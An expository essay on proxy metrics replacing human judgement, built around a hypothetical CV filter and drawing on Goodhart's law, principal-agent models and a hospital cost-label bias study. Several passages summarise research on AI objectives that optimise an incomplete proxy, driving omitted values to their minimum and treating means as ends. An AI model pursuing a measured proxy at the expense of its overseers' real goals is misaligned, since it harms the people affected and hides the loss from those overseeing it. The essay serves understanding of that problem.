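# Proxy metrics in place of human judgement in automated decisions

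## From a manager's judgement to a metric

A proxy metric is a measurable quantity that an organisation uses in place of something it cares about but cannot measure directly. Employers, lenders and hospitals build proxy metrics into software that sorts people. A program now decides in seconds who gets an interview or a loan, a decision that a manager or loan officer used to make by considering the case. The program's decisions are often about as good and far cheaper. But sometimes the program makes decisions that no responsible person would have approved, and the organisation keeps accepting them because the figures it monitors look good. A hypothetical job opening shows how this can happen in CV screening.

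A haulage firm advertises for a transport planner and 400 people apply. Forty of them could do the job well, but the firm doesn't know which ones or how many. Reading a CV properly takes 6 minutes, so reading them all would take the operations manager 40 hours. Instead, the firm installs a filter that scores every CV and passes on the top 50, of which 17 are from capable applicants. The manager reads those 50 in 5 hours, interviews a few of the applicants and hires someone who turns out fine.

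| | Manager reads everything | Filter first | Does the firm record it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading time | 40 hours | 5 hours | Yes |
| Vacancy filled | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Capable people among those read | 40 | 17 | No |
| Capable people rejected unread | 0 | 23 | No |

The filter does better than chance. Of the people it passes, 34% are capable, compared with 10% of the whole pool, and fifty applicants chosen at random would include about five capable people. It is right about 344 of the 400 applicants, or 86%, but a filter that rejected everybody would be right about 360, or 90%, so accuracy alone is a poor measure of its usefulness. The firm did hire a planner, but nobody collected the facts needed to work out what it lost, such as whether one of the 23 capable applicants the filter rejected would have been much better than the person hired. The firm's monthly report shows 35 hours saved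 and a post filled, and it would show the same if the filter had rejected 39 capable people and kept one.

### From the wish to the cut-off

The firm wants a planner whose lorries leave full and on time, whom the drivers trust, and who will still be there in three years. This is the *target*, which is what the organisation wants from the decision. Usually nobody can measure it when making the decision.

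The personnel officer then writes a job description, which can ask only for what an applicant can show on paper: three years in a planning post, experience with a named piece of routing software, and a certificate. The description already leaves out the drivers' trust and adds the three years, which nobody wanted for their own sake.

The filter is a learning system, a program that works out its own scoring rule from past examples. The firm gives the supplier five years of applications, each marked "hired" or "not hired". That mark is the *label*, the recorded outcome that the system learns to predict. It is convenient because the firm has it for every past applicant. A record of how well people did the job would be closer to the target, but the firm has that only for the people it hired. Statisticians call this problem *selective labels*, meaning that outcomes exist only for the cases that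 a person or an earlier system accepted.

The system derives a score from the labels, which roughly measures how much a new CV resembles the CVs of people the firm hired before. This score predicts the label. The score, the label and the three years' experience are all *proxies*, measurable quantities that stand in for the target.

Last, somebody sets a cut-off. The filter keeps 50 CVs, the top 12.5%, because the manager can get through that many in a day, regardless of how many capable people applied. The cut-off determines the *selection pressure*, meaning how strongly the system favours high values of the proxy. Keeping only 25 people would raise the pressure, and any gap between proxy and target tends to matter more as the pressure rises. The 23 capable people below the cut-off are *false rejections*, meaning candidates the filter rejects who would have met the target.

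*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) presents this chain as a causal diagram for decisions in which a model advises a person. Y* is the unobserved thing that the human expert cares about, and Y is the recorded proxy that the model predicts. In an example from employment, Y* is job performance and Y is supervisors' performance reviews; in another example, Y* is creditworthiness and Y is loan default. The diagram also separates X, the information available to the model, from Z, the context that only the human has, such as what a social worker learns over the telephone. Predicting Y more accurately does not by itself make Y a better measure of Y*, and the model cannot use Z at all. The framework assumes that a human decision still follows the prediction or is combined with it. No human decision is involved for 350 of the haulage firm's applicants, so anything the manager knows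 that is missing from the CV cannot affect the outcome.

The vacancy involves a second proxy, which is easily confused with the score. The firm uses the score as a proxy for a candidate's ability, and the hours saved as a proxy for the quality of the screening when it decides whether to keep the filter and how strict to make it. The hours saved are measured accurately, but they can't show when the filter has become too strict. Each person removed from the shortlist saves another 6 minutes, so a filter that passed only one CV would save 39 hours and 54 minutes and, by this measure, look like the best on the market.

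### What "the manager would have chosen" can mean

One of the 23, whom we'll call Keane, spent eleven years in the army, the last four planning road convoys, and then eighteen months at home looking after her father. She has never held a civilian planning post, and her employment dates have a gap. That makes her an *atypical candidate*, one whose record differs from those used to write the rule or those in the training data. The filter rejected her. Would the manager have rejected her too?

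If the manager had read all 400 CVs himself, he would in practice have rejected the candidate, as the filter did. He would have reached her CV late on the fourth day, seen no job title he recognised, and moved on in twenty seconds.

If the manager had the relevant facts, including what an army convoy planner does all day, and an uninterrupted half hour to consider them, he would invite the applicant in, even though the filter rejected her. That is his *considered judgement*, the decision a responsible person would reach with the relevant facts and enough time.

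Another option is to show the manager the result and ask whether he approves. He sees fifty decent CVs and a new planner who is doing fine, so he says yes. He doesn't consider Keane, because she is not on the list. If he learns six months later that a competitor hired her and now runs fuller lorries than he does, he will call the filter a disgrace. His approval depends on what somebody chooses to show him, and on hindsight he could not have had at the time.

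The standard used here is the manager's considered judgement. Data on choices made in practice is much easier to find, since old hiring records consist of little else, but those choices can't serve as the standard. A filter that learns from "was hired" learns to reproduce them, including those a manager made when tired, and would then score perfectly against a standard made of the same choices. Approval after the fact is also unreliable, because a manager may approve of the results only because the rejected people are out of sight. Considered judgement can't be observed directly, so a firm can only approximate it by giving a responsible person some of the cases, along with the facts and the time to judge them.

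*Divergence* is a difference between the system's decision and the considered judgement of the person responsible for it. Keane's rejection is both a divergence and a false rejection, but either can occur without the other. Another of the 23 may have sent in a CV so thin that no careful reader would have picked it, and that would be a false rejection without divergence. The manager might also, after careful thought, have wanted to interview someone with an excellent CV who would have been bad at the job. If the filter rejected that person, it diverged from his judgement but made the right decision.

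The manager can think that Keane deserved an interview and still think, with all the information in front of him, that saving 35 hours per vacancy is worth losing some capable applicants. A firm with a thousand vacancies a year may reasonably accept divergences that it would regret individually, so a divergence does not by itself show that the filter is a bad policy. But someone has to make that trade knowingly, and nobody at the haulage firm could have, because nobody knew the figure of 23.

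### Errors, discrimination and cheating

Divergence is different from a model making a mistake, discriminating, or being gamed by other applicants. All three of these happen, and people tend to cite one of them when they find out that a screen has rejected somebody good.

Random prediction error is the error that remains after a system has used the available information as well as anyone could. For example, two applicants with identical CVs may join identical firms, and one thrives while the other soon leaves. A careful manager and a good filter would both have missed the difference, so there is error but no divergence. Divergence can also occur without error. Suppose the filter perfectly predicts its label, which is whether the firm, on its past habits, would have hired the applicant. Its prediction error is zero, but it still rejects Keane. Noise can cause a divergence in a single case,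 such as when a garbled file makes the filter reject a candidate the manager would have wanted. But such errors are random, so the same candidate may get through next time, whereas every firm that uses a similar filter will reject Keane and other convoy planners.

A filter can discriminate against a protected group without diverging from a manager's considered judgement, because that judgement may itself be unfair. If a manager with every fact and time to think would still turn down women for the planning desk, a filter that turns them down matches the manager's judgement. A filter can also diverge without discriminating, for example by rejecting former soldiers of both sexes and every ethnic group at the same rate. If more women than men in the pool have spent time at home caring for relatives, a penalty for gaps in employment dates may produce both problems at once, and Guerdan and colleagues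 cite a health-care case in which a poor choice of label introduced racial disparities in access to resources. An audit that compares pass rates between protected groups would catch that kind of overlap, but it would miss Keane's case if the rates were equal.

*Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) models how applicants cheat a scoring rule. A statistician learns the rule from honest past data and then publishes it. The outcome y depends on an applicant's traits through weights, y = β₀ + Σβⱼxⱼ + ε, where ε is random noise. Future applicants can inflate any trait by an amount a, at a cost. In the simplest version the cost is (c/2)a², so doubling the inflation quadruples the cost. Inflating a trait with weight β raises the score by βa, and an applicant does best by setting a = β/c, which raises the score by β²/c. With a weight of 2 points per year of experience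 and c = 4, every applicant claims an extra half-year and gains one point.

If inflating a score takes everyone the same effort, all scores rise by the same amount. The cheating causes no divergence, because the order of the applicants does not change and a top-50 cut-off picks the same fifty people, who gain nothing from their effort. If the effort depends on the size of the lie relative to the truth, people with more of a trait inflate it more, and the order can change. The model assumes that the statistician has clean data on the outcome of interest, so only the applicants' behaviour can go wrong. At the haulage firm, by contrast, all 400 applicants told the truth, and the filter still rejected 23 people who could have done the job.

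### Goodhart, Campbell and Kerr

The best-known warning about metrics comes from central banking. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for totals of money and deposits that had until then moved steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. According to *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account in Charles Goodhart's voice that somebody reposted without attribution, the worst breakdowns came in whichever total a country had picked as its target. Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, told a conference in Sydney in 1975 that a pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In an interview for the book *Tickbox*, which Radix UK's *Big data* quotes, he remarked that he is better known "for a throwaway line in a speech" than for his serious articles.

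The version most people know is later and broader. "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" comes from Strathern (1997), in *'Improving ratings'*, an anthropologist's paper on the auditing of British universities. "Target" there means a number that people must hit, whereas here it means the thing that the number stands in for. The slogan is too strong, since the haulage firm's score is under real pressure and still picks out capable people at more than three times the rate of a lottery. Recent work on machine learning is more careful. *On the strength of Goodhart's law* (Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi) describes attempts to separate cases where optimising a proxy serves the intended goal from cases where it does harm.

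Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on the evaluation of social programmes, had been making a similar point in the same years. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, credits the two men with noticing the problem independently, Campbell first. Under Campbell's law, the more a society relies on a number for its decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt the number, and the more the number distorts the process it should be monitoring. One of Campbell's cases, which V. F. Ridgway had described in 1956, is close to CV screening. A public employment service judged its interviewers by how many interviews they held, and so, as Martin, an accounting professor, summarises the case, they held fast interviews and placed very few applicants. Campbell added that when an office used a better metric, the number of placements, the staff concentrated on the people who were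 easiest to place and neglected those who most needed the service.

The management scholar Steven Kerr published the essay *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* in 1975. In an updated version, Kerr (1995) begins by observing that most organisms find out what is rewarded and then do it, or pretend to, often to the virtual exclusion of everything else. The haulage firm rewards its personnel department for hours saved but hopes to get good planners.

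In *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, Boettger and Greer (1994) object to Kerr's word "folly". They argue that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals, and that a reward that seems inconsistent with the stated goal may serve the other one. A firm that needs a planner by Monday, for example, really does want speed. A metric's departure from the official aim is therefore little evidence of folly, and one has to ask whether the person responsible, knowing what the metric leaves out, would still stand by the results.

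Goodhart, Campbell and Kerr wrote about bankers, policemen and employees who respond to a measure. In the vacancy, the filter can do harm without anyone responding to it. It sorts a fixed pile of honest CVs, and the harm comes from the criteria it uses and how selective it is. Their work explains well why a personnel department might grow attached to its measure of hours saved, but it doesn't explain Keane's rejection.

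### Four premises

That argument has four premises:

1. The metric omits something that the person responsible values.
2. The system selects on the metric hard enough for the omission to change who gets through.
3. Nobody who could correct the result sees the affected cases.
4. In those cases the considered judgement is a better guide to the target than the system's decision.

If all four hold, the system will keep making worse decisions than a responsible person with the facts and enough time would, and the organisation will not find out.

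The premises are separate claims and need separate evidence. Every metric omits something, so an omission alone is a trivial complaint. Keane missed the interview because the score ignored her army experience and the cut-off was at 50. If the haulage firm had used the score only to reject the bottom 20 of the 400, she would probably have passed, and the omission would have done her no harm.

Whether the mistake lasts depends on whether someone who can correct it sees it. The manager sees only the fifty CVs that got through. The personnel department sees the hours saved, and the supplier can confirm that the score predicts "was hired". Keane knows what she can do, but all she has is a form email. If the manager also received ten rejected CVs every month, he might well notice the convoy planners and have the rule changed, and the omission would then be an ordinary, known fault. The reposted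 account of Goodhart's law points out that authorities who have set a target often want to show that they met it, and may go easy on manipulation when they notice it. A department that has announced 35 hours saved per vacancy is in much the same position, which gives it a motive for not looking for the filter's mistakes.

The claim about the manager's considered judgement is the most open to doubt. Guerdan and colleagues acknowledge that much research has found statistical predictions more accurate than experts on many tasks. They also observe that these studies usually measure accuracy against the recorded label, so an expert who weighs something the label leaves out is marked wrong for it. Neither point settles what would have happened with Keane. Even if the manager's considered judgement of her would have been right, the filter replaced a twenty-second judgement at the end of the fourth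 day, and a firm that switched the filter off would go back to judgements like that.

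## What a single metric leaves out

Leaving something out of a metric does harm when pursuing what is measured makes the omitted thing worse, or when knowing about it would have changed the decision. Economists explained how this happens among employees well before anyone applied the idea to software.

### Two tasks and one bonus

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected the teachers to work harder. Critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and written expression for what the test covers, and thought a fixed salary would be better than a bonus that rewarded only part of the job. The standard economic model could not represent the critics' argument because it gave the worker only one task.

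In the new model, a worker divides her time between several tasks. In the simplest version, how tired she gets depends only on the total hours she works. She will willingly do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage, and the employer can add a bonus for whatever it can measure.

Suppose a recruiter works 8 hours a day for a fixed salary. She can sort CVs, which her employer counts, or telephone applicants whose careers are hard to understand on paper, which nobody counts. The day's value to the employer is £10 × (hours sorting) × (hours telephoning), so neither task is worth anything without the other. The personal cost to her of working h hours is (h − 8)² pounds, which is zero at 8 hours and rises increasingly fast beyond that.

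An employee on a fixed salary doesn't mind how she splits her day between sorting CVs and telephoning. Her employer asks for 4 hours of each, and the day is worth £160. The employer then adds a bonus of £5 for each hour's worth of sorted CVs. Moving an hour from the telephone to the CVs now earns her £5 for no extra effort, so she moves all of them. She also stays later, until the £5 only just makes up for the burden of another hour. If h is the number of hours she works, this happens when 2(h − 8) = 5, or h = 10.5. Her sorting time rises from 4 hours to 10.5, and the value of the day falls from £160 to zero. A smaller bonus would not fix this. At £1, she works 8.5 hours and still spends none of them on the telephone.

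Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a homeowner who can measure whether a building contractor finishes on time but cannot measure courtesy or attention to detail. They prove that if the job is worthless without those qualities, the best contract pays a flat fee with no bonus for punctuality, even when the contractor doesn't mind risk. They use this to explain why home remodelling contracts seldom reward timely completion while commercial building contracts, whose buyers can specify and check quality, often do.

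The collapse is total in these examples because the two tasks compete hour for hour. Holmstrom and Milgrom also derive the best bonus for cases where they compete less. When the worker is indifferent to risk and still does some of each task, it is

α₁ = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

where B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more measured work, B₂ is the value of a little more unmeasured work, and the ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of unmeasured work that each extra hour of measured work displaces. If sorting is worth £10 an hour, telephoning is worth £15, and an hour of sorting displaces half an hour of telephoning, the best bonus is 10 − 7.50, or £2.50. If it displaces a whole hour, the answer is −£5, and the employer should pay her to sort less. But if sorting makes the telephoning easier, perhaps because she learns whom to ring, the ratio is negative and the bonus should be more than £10.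 Rewarding the measured task is then good for the unmeasured one too.

The evidence for the model is mostly that real contracts fit it. Studies of the electronics industry found that firms tended to employ their own sales staff rather than independent representatives where an individual's sales were hard to measure. In fast food, franchisees keep at least 90% of extra sales, while managers of company-owned outlets typically get no explicit incentive. Other explanations are possible. Holmstrom and Milgrom themselves mention that homeowners keep changing the design, which would make a deadline clause worthless anyway.

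A screening program has no working day to divide, so the model fits the people around the program better than the program itself. The remedy of a flat salary doesn't carry over either, because it relies on an employee still doing some unmeasured work when asked, and a program does only what its objective and rules make it do. Still, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes specifying objectives for AI as closely related to the problem in economics of designing incentives for someone whose actions can't be fully observed.

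### When the omitted qualities compete with the measured ones

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who gives a program an objective to optimise. The person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but the objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so the attributes cannot all be high at once, and each has a lowest possible value. The program keeps raising its score on that objective for as long as it can.

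One example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of these four, and their squares can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and the limited space on the screen. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the objective because the other two are harder to measure. The figures below illustrate a possible outcome, with zero as the lowest possible value.

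| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Objective | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The objective rises throughout, while total value rises at first and then falls below its starting level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried every pair of attributes in their example as the objective, and in each case the designers eventually ended up worse off than at the start.

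The program can settle only where every attribute omitted from its objective is at its minimum. To prove this, suppose it has settled while diversity, an omitted attribute, is still above its minimum. Reducing diversity slightly would free some attention, which the program could use to increase revenue. That would raise the objective, so the program could not have settled there. The same argument applies to every other omitted attribute.

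This need not be a bad outcome overall, since the minimum might be tolerable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore look for conditions under which the person is sure to end up worse off. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction must lead to an impossible or undesirable state. Precisely, for every level of value u, the set of feasible states worth at least u must be compact, meaning closed and bounded. Optimising any incomplete objective then eventually brings total value down to any chosen level, provided at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

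The Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of research, lists simpler conditions that are enough for a loss. The attributes' minimum values must be low. The resources needed to raise one attribute, and the benefit of raising it, must not depend on the levels of the others. Each unit of increase must always use at least some fixed amount of resources, and the returns from each attribute must diminish towards zero. In an ordinary case, the loss comes mostly from these diminishing returns. The first gains in revenue may be worth some loss of diversity, but later gains are worth less and less and still use up attention.

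The argument holds only if the attributes compete for something. If they don't, cutting diversity doesn't help the program raise its objective, and leaving diversity out of the objective means at most a missed chance to improve diversity. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that if the program must hold every omitted attribute constant, and the objective matches the person's preferences over the remaining attributes, then any gain in the objective is a real gain. They concede that this would be hard to arrange, since the list of omitted attributes is presumably long and partly unknown.

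The theorem only partly fits a CV screen. A filter doesn't use up anybody's army experience, but applicants do compete for places on the shortlist, so a place that goes to someone with a high score is lost to someone whose strengths are not in the score. However, the theorem needs an attribute that can fall very far, whereas a filter chooses from a fixed pool and can't make the shortlist worse than the worst applicants in it. The meta-review for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), records a similar doubt about how far the results apply to current systems. The theorem is best read as a list of things to check, and it doesn't estimate how much harm any actual hiring screen does.

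### Predicting cost when the target is need

The best measurements of the effects of omitting something from a metric come from American health care. Health systems there run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to rank the patients. The industry estimates that such tools score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

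*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) draws on the scores, inputs and label of one widely used tool at a large academic hospital, along with the patients' health records. The main sample covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider enrolling their patients above the 55th.

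The hospital wanted to predict patients' need for care, but the label was each patient's total medical cost in the coming year. Race was not an input.

At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, while White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score. Yet the tool predicted cost, its label, about equally well for both groups, so checking its predictions against that label would have revealed little wrong. In the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

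Black patients cost the health system $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes, including transport, competing demands from work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors perceive Black patients. An accurate forecast of spending reproduces this gap, so a sicker Black patient and a healthier White patient can have the same expected bill and therefore get the same score.

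To see how much the label mattered, the researchers trained three new predictors in the same way on two thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost from emergency visits and hospital stays, and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group under the total-cost label and 26.7% under the chronic-conditions label. However, the chronic-conditions label was worse at identifying the most expensive patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, about a quarter less than the 16.5% under the total-cost label.

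The study is better known for a larger figure, an estimate that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. This comes from a simulation that replaces healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin are equally ill. The swaps rely on how ill the patients turned out to be, information that is unavailable when the software assigns the scores. The rise from 14.1% to 26.7% is therefore a better guide to what a hospital could achieve by changing the label.

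Doctors had a chance to correct the scores but changed little. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. Choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions within each band of scores would have produced 26.9%.

Guerdan and colleagues divide the building of a predictive tool into two steps. In the measurement step, somebody decides what recorded quantity will represent the target. In the prediction step, the program learns to predict that quantity. Developers can test the prediction step on data they have held back, but they can't test the measurement step that way because the target isn't in the data. A tool can therefore pass testing even when its label is a poor proxy for the target. Guerdan and colleagues also found that 66 of 72 experiments on people making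 decisions with algorithmic help treated the proxy and the target as the same thing.

One check they recommend is to train a program on one proxy and see how well it predicts other plausible ones. On the hospital's data, this check would have missed the problem if applied to all patients together, because each of the three new predictors did reasonably well on the others' outcomes. The researchers found the problem only when they compared illness between two groups with equal scores. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would have passed a conventional validity check as a label. That is plausible for a check on the whole population, but Obermeyer and colleagues were also checking validity when they compared scores with illness separately for each group.

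The haulage firm's label, "was hired", has the same defect, but it is harder to notice. Comparing Black and White patients was an obvious step in the hospital study. Nobody at the firm has a reason to compare former convoy planners with everyone else until somebody suspects that the filter treats them badly.

### Accurate predictions with omitted payoffs

A prediction can match its target exactly and still lead to a decision the responsible person would reject, because that person also cares about things the target leaves out. Researchers call these missing considerations *omitted payoffs*. Guerdan and colleagues observe that the term sometimes covers poor labels as well, but here it refers only to the missing considerations.

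In the usual example, a judge decides whether to release a defendant on bail, and a risk tool estimates the chance that the defendant will reoffend or fail to appear. Even if the estimate were perfect, the judge would still have to weigh it against the defendant's liberty, which the prediction doesn't account for. Guerdan and colleagues cite Green and Chen's argument that more accurate predictions don't amount to better policy when such considerations are left out.

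The Oracle Test, a thought experiment that Guerdan and colleagues take from a study of child-welfare screening, asks what concerns would remain if a program could predict its label perfectly. It helps to find both wrong labels and omitted payoffs. A perfect forecast of medical spending, for example, would still put Black patients at a disadvantage. To tell the two faults apart, suppose the program could predict the target itself. The hospital would then have a perfect forecast of need, which would solve its labelling problem, but the judge with a perfect forecast of reoffending would still have to decide how much a defendant's freedom is worth.

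Payoffs matter even when ability is the only thing an employer cares about. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) gives a simple hiring example. A good worker is worth 1 to the firm, a bad one is worth 0, and hiring anyone costs c, a value between 0 and 1. Turning away a good worker therefore loses 1 − c, and hiring a bad one loses c. The firm does best to hire any applicant whose chance of being good is at least c. An applicant with a 30% chance should get the job if c is 0.2 but not if c is 0.4, although the prediction is the same. The haulage firm set its cut-off without making this comparison.

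Employers usually care about more than each person's ability. The firm might want planners who can cover for one another, and its manager might think that people returning to work after caring for relatives deserve serious consideration. Even a perfect forecast of each applicant's performance would leave out both concerns. Whether an applicant and other planners can cover for one another depends on who else works there, so a score based only on that applicant's CV can't measure it.

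If a model predicts the wrong thing, training it on a new label can fix the problem. But a new label isn't enough when the decision also affects a goal that the prediction leaves out. The organisation then has to change how it uses the prediction, and someone has to decide how much that other goal should count.

### Cost and revenue as objectives

Commercial systems often optimise money directly, or *conversion*, the share of people who take a step the firm wants, such as clicking, buying or applying. Firms do want revenue and low costs, so these are easy to mistake for the whole goal.

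The economists Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker analysed a field test of a job advertisement that the advertiser intended to be gender-neutral. Fewer women than men saw it, even though nobody had instructed the delivery system to prefer men. The system optimised for cost, and women were more expensive to reach because other advertisers were competing for their attention.

Some invented prices show how optimising for cost alone can skew who sees an advertisement. Suppose it costs 10p to show an advertisement to a man and 12p to show it to a woman. A budget of £110 buys 1,100 views if they all go to men, or 1,000 views split evenly. The all-male campaign costs 10p per view instead of 11p, so a system that optimises only cost per view will choose it. A better cost forecast won't help, because the forecast is already accurate. The metric omits equal reach, which competes with low cost per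 view for the same budget. At these prices, an employer who cared about reaching women could get an even split for 100 fewer views, and many employers would probably accept that if offered the choice.

Ron Kohavi and colleagues reported an experiment on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, in which a fault gave users worse results. Queries and revenue per user both rose, because people who hadn't found what they wanted searched again, and advertisements became more attractive beside poor results. Both figures were correct, but a team that kept whatever change raised them would have kept the fault.

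Queries per user equals visits per user multiplied by queries per visit. A better search engine should bring people back more often and let them finish each visit with fewer queries. A worse one raises queries per visit immediately, but people may take months to give up on it. A short experiment can therefore show a rise in queries per user and miss the later fall in visits.

People enter search queries to get answers, so counting queries treats a means as an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses a small model to examine how bad this mistake can be. An agent can stay at an intermediate goal or move on to a final one. The final goal brings a large reward M, but the agent must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. If the objective gives even a little credit for the intermediate goal, the agent can collect an average of M/20 by staying there for good. This is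 more than it would average by moving on, so it never does. The model applies to systems that plan over time, not to a filter that scores each CV once. It suggests that even a small weight on the number of queries could be risky for a search engine that learns from users' behaviour.

### Better labels and more metrics

All of these problems may be design faults that a better label or a few more metrics would fix. The hospital study supports this view, since changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group. Comparing labels may also need little data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tests a method for spotting distorted labels on the same problem, using a sample of 1,024 patients, or 3% of the data available, with equal numbers of Black and White patients. According to the study, the method could use that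 sample to identify the least biased label among total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions, but someone still had to propose those three candidates.

The hospital had health records for patients whether or not they had enrolled in the programme, so it could work out a better label for everyone. The haulage firm can't do that, because its labels are selective. Even if its filter learned from "did the job well" instead of "was hired", it would still learn only about people the firm had hired.

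Other omissions are easier to measure once someone notices them. The number of women who saw an advertisement may already be in the delivery data, and a search engine's logs contain the repeated queries. The firm's files don't record what an army convoy planner does all day, but a telephone call would provide the answer. The firm measures time saved, though, and the call would reduce it, which is the kind of conflict Holmstrom and Milgrom describe.

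Drivers' trust in a planner is harder to measure. The firm could survey the drivers, but only about planners who already work there, and their answers might reflect who had been giving them the pleasant routes. The survey would be another proxy with omissions of its own, though it could still be useful. Guerdan and colleagues recommend drawing on several proxies, as is standard in psychology and medical testing, because each is flawed. But no survey can determine how many saved hours one capable applicant is worth. Someone would have to decide that even if the firm knew exactly how many capable applicants it was losing and how many hours it was saving.

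Adding metrics helps in the content-recommendation example. If the designers can also measure diversity and add it to the objective, the program ends with revenue, engagement and diversity at about 5.8 each and well-being at zero. The total is 17.3, which is higher than the 14.1 reached with two metrics but still below the initial 18. Under the conditions of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, leaving out even one attribute eventually causes a loss if that attribute can fall far enough.

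One proposal is to keep changing the objective. At each review, the person finds the attributes that would add the most value for the resources they use, puts them in the objective, and lets the program run for a short time. In the content example, the value gained per unit of resource is 1/(2s), where s is the attribute's current level. At the start this is 1/4 for revenue, 1/8 for engagement, and 1/12 each for diversity and well-being, so the designers' original choice of metrics was right. At the midway point all four are equal at 1/10, and pushing revenue and engagement further reduces total value.

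Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such reviews guarantee an improvement as long as the program doesn't waste resources and changes things slowly compared with the time between reviews. If the program may waste resources, the safest course in their model is to switch it off immediately. The reviews also require someone to notice the midway point. The objective doesn't indicate when that is, since revenue and engagement are both still rising, and well-being is the attribute that the designers found hardest to measure.

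## Why selecting harder on a proxy widens the gap

Keane's rejection depended on both what the haulage firm's score left out and how strict its cut-off was. In a small statistical model, the gap between proxy and target grows as the firm gets stricter, though this doesn't necessarily leave the firm worse off.

### A worked example with a correlation of 0.4

Suppose that the proxy P (the filter's score) and the target T (how well the applicant would do the job) both follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Their correlation is 0.4. Then

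T = 0.4P + 0.917E

where E is everything about the applicant's ability that the score misses. E is also standard normal and is independent of P. The 0.917 is √(1 − 0.4²), which keeps the standard deviation of T at 1.

The firm keeps everyone whose score is above a cut-off z. It doesn't select on E, so E averages zero among the people it keeps, and their mean target value is 0.4 times their mean proxy value. The mean proxy value is the average of P over the part of the bell curve above z. This equals φ(z)/q, where φ(z) is the height of the curve at the cut-off and q is the share of applicants kept. For the top 10%, z is 1.28 and the height is 0.1755, so the mean proxy value is about 1.75 and the mean target value is 0.70. For the top 1%, z is 2.33 and the height is 0.0267, so the mean proxy value is 2.67 and the mean target value is 1.07.

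| Share kept | Mean proxy | Mean target | Shortfall | Correlation among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 0.70 | 1.05 | 0.18 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 1.07 | 1.60 | 0.13 |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | 1.35 | 2.02 | 0.11 |

The shortfall is always 60% of the mean proxy value, so it grows every time the firm tightens the cut-off. The mean target value rises too, so a firm that judged its shortlist by the score alone would be right that a stricter cut-off gave it better people on average, even though it would badly overestimate them. Going from the top 10% to the top 1% means turning away nine in ten people on the shortlist to raise the mean target value by only 0.37. The score also becomes a poor way to rank the people who remain, because its correlation with the target among them has fallen from 0.4 to 0.13.

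The average also doesn't show how many capable applicants the filter rejects, where "capable" means in the top 10% on the target. With the cut-off at the top 10%, about 27% of the shortlist is capable, and the filter rejects 73% of all capable applicants. At the top 1%, the shortlist is 41% capable, and the filter rejects 96% of all capable applicants. Most of those rejections aren't due to the proxy, since even a perfect score would reject 90% of capable applicants at that cut-off for lack of places. The haulage firm's filter is somewhat better than this one. Its shortlist is 34% capable, which corresponds to a correlation of a little under 0.6.

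### Four ways a proxy can fail

In the table, the target never falls. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms that break the link between a metric and a goal, and the table shows only one of them.

This is *regressional* Goodhart. An imperfect score mixes the target with other things, so a firm that selects high scores selects for both. In a CV screen, the other things include whether an applicant happened to describe a job in the words the software looks for. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact metric. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone, and suggests that this form is the easiest to deal with because Bayesian statistics can correct for it. For the top 1% in the table, the correction lowers the expected value of the target from 2.67 to 1.07.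 This helps a firm decide whether anyone on the list is worth hiring, but it doesn't change who is on the list, because it shrinks every score in the same proportion.

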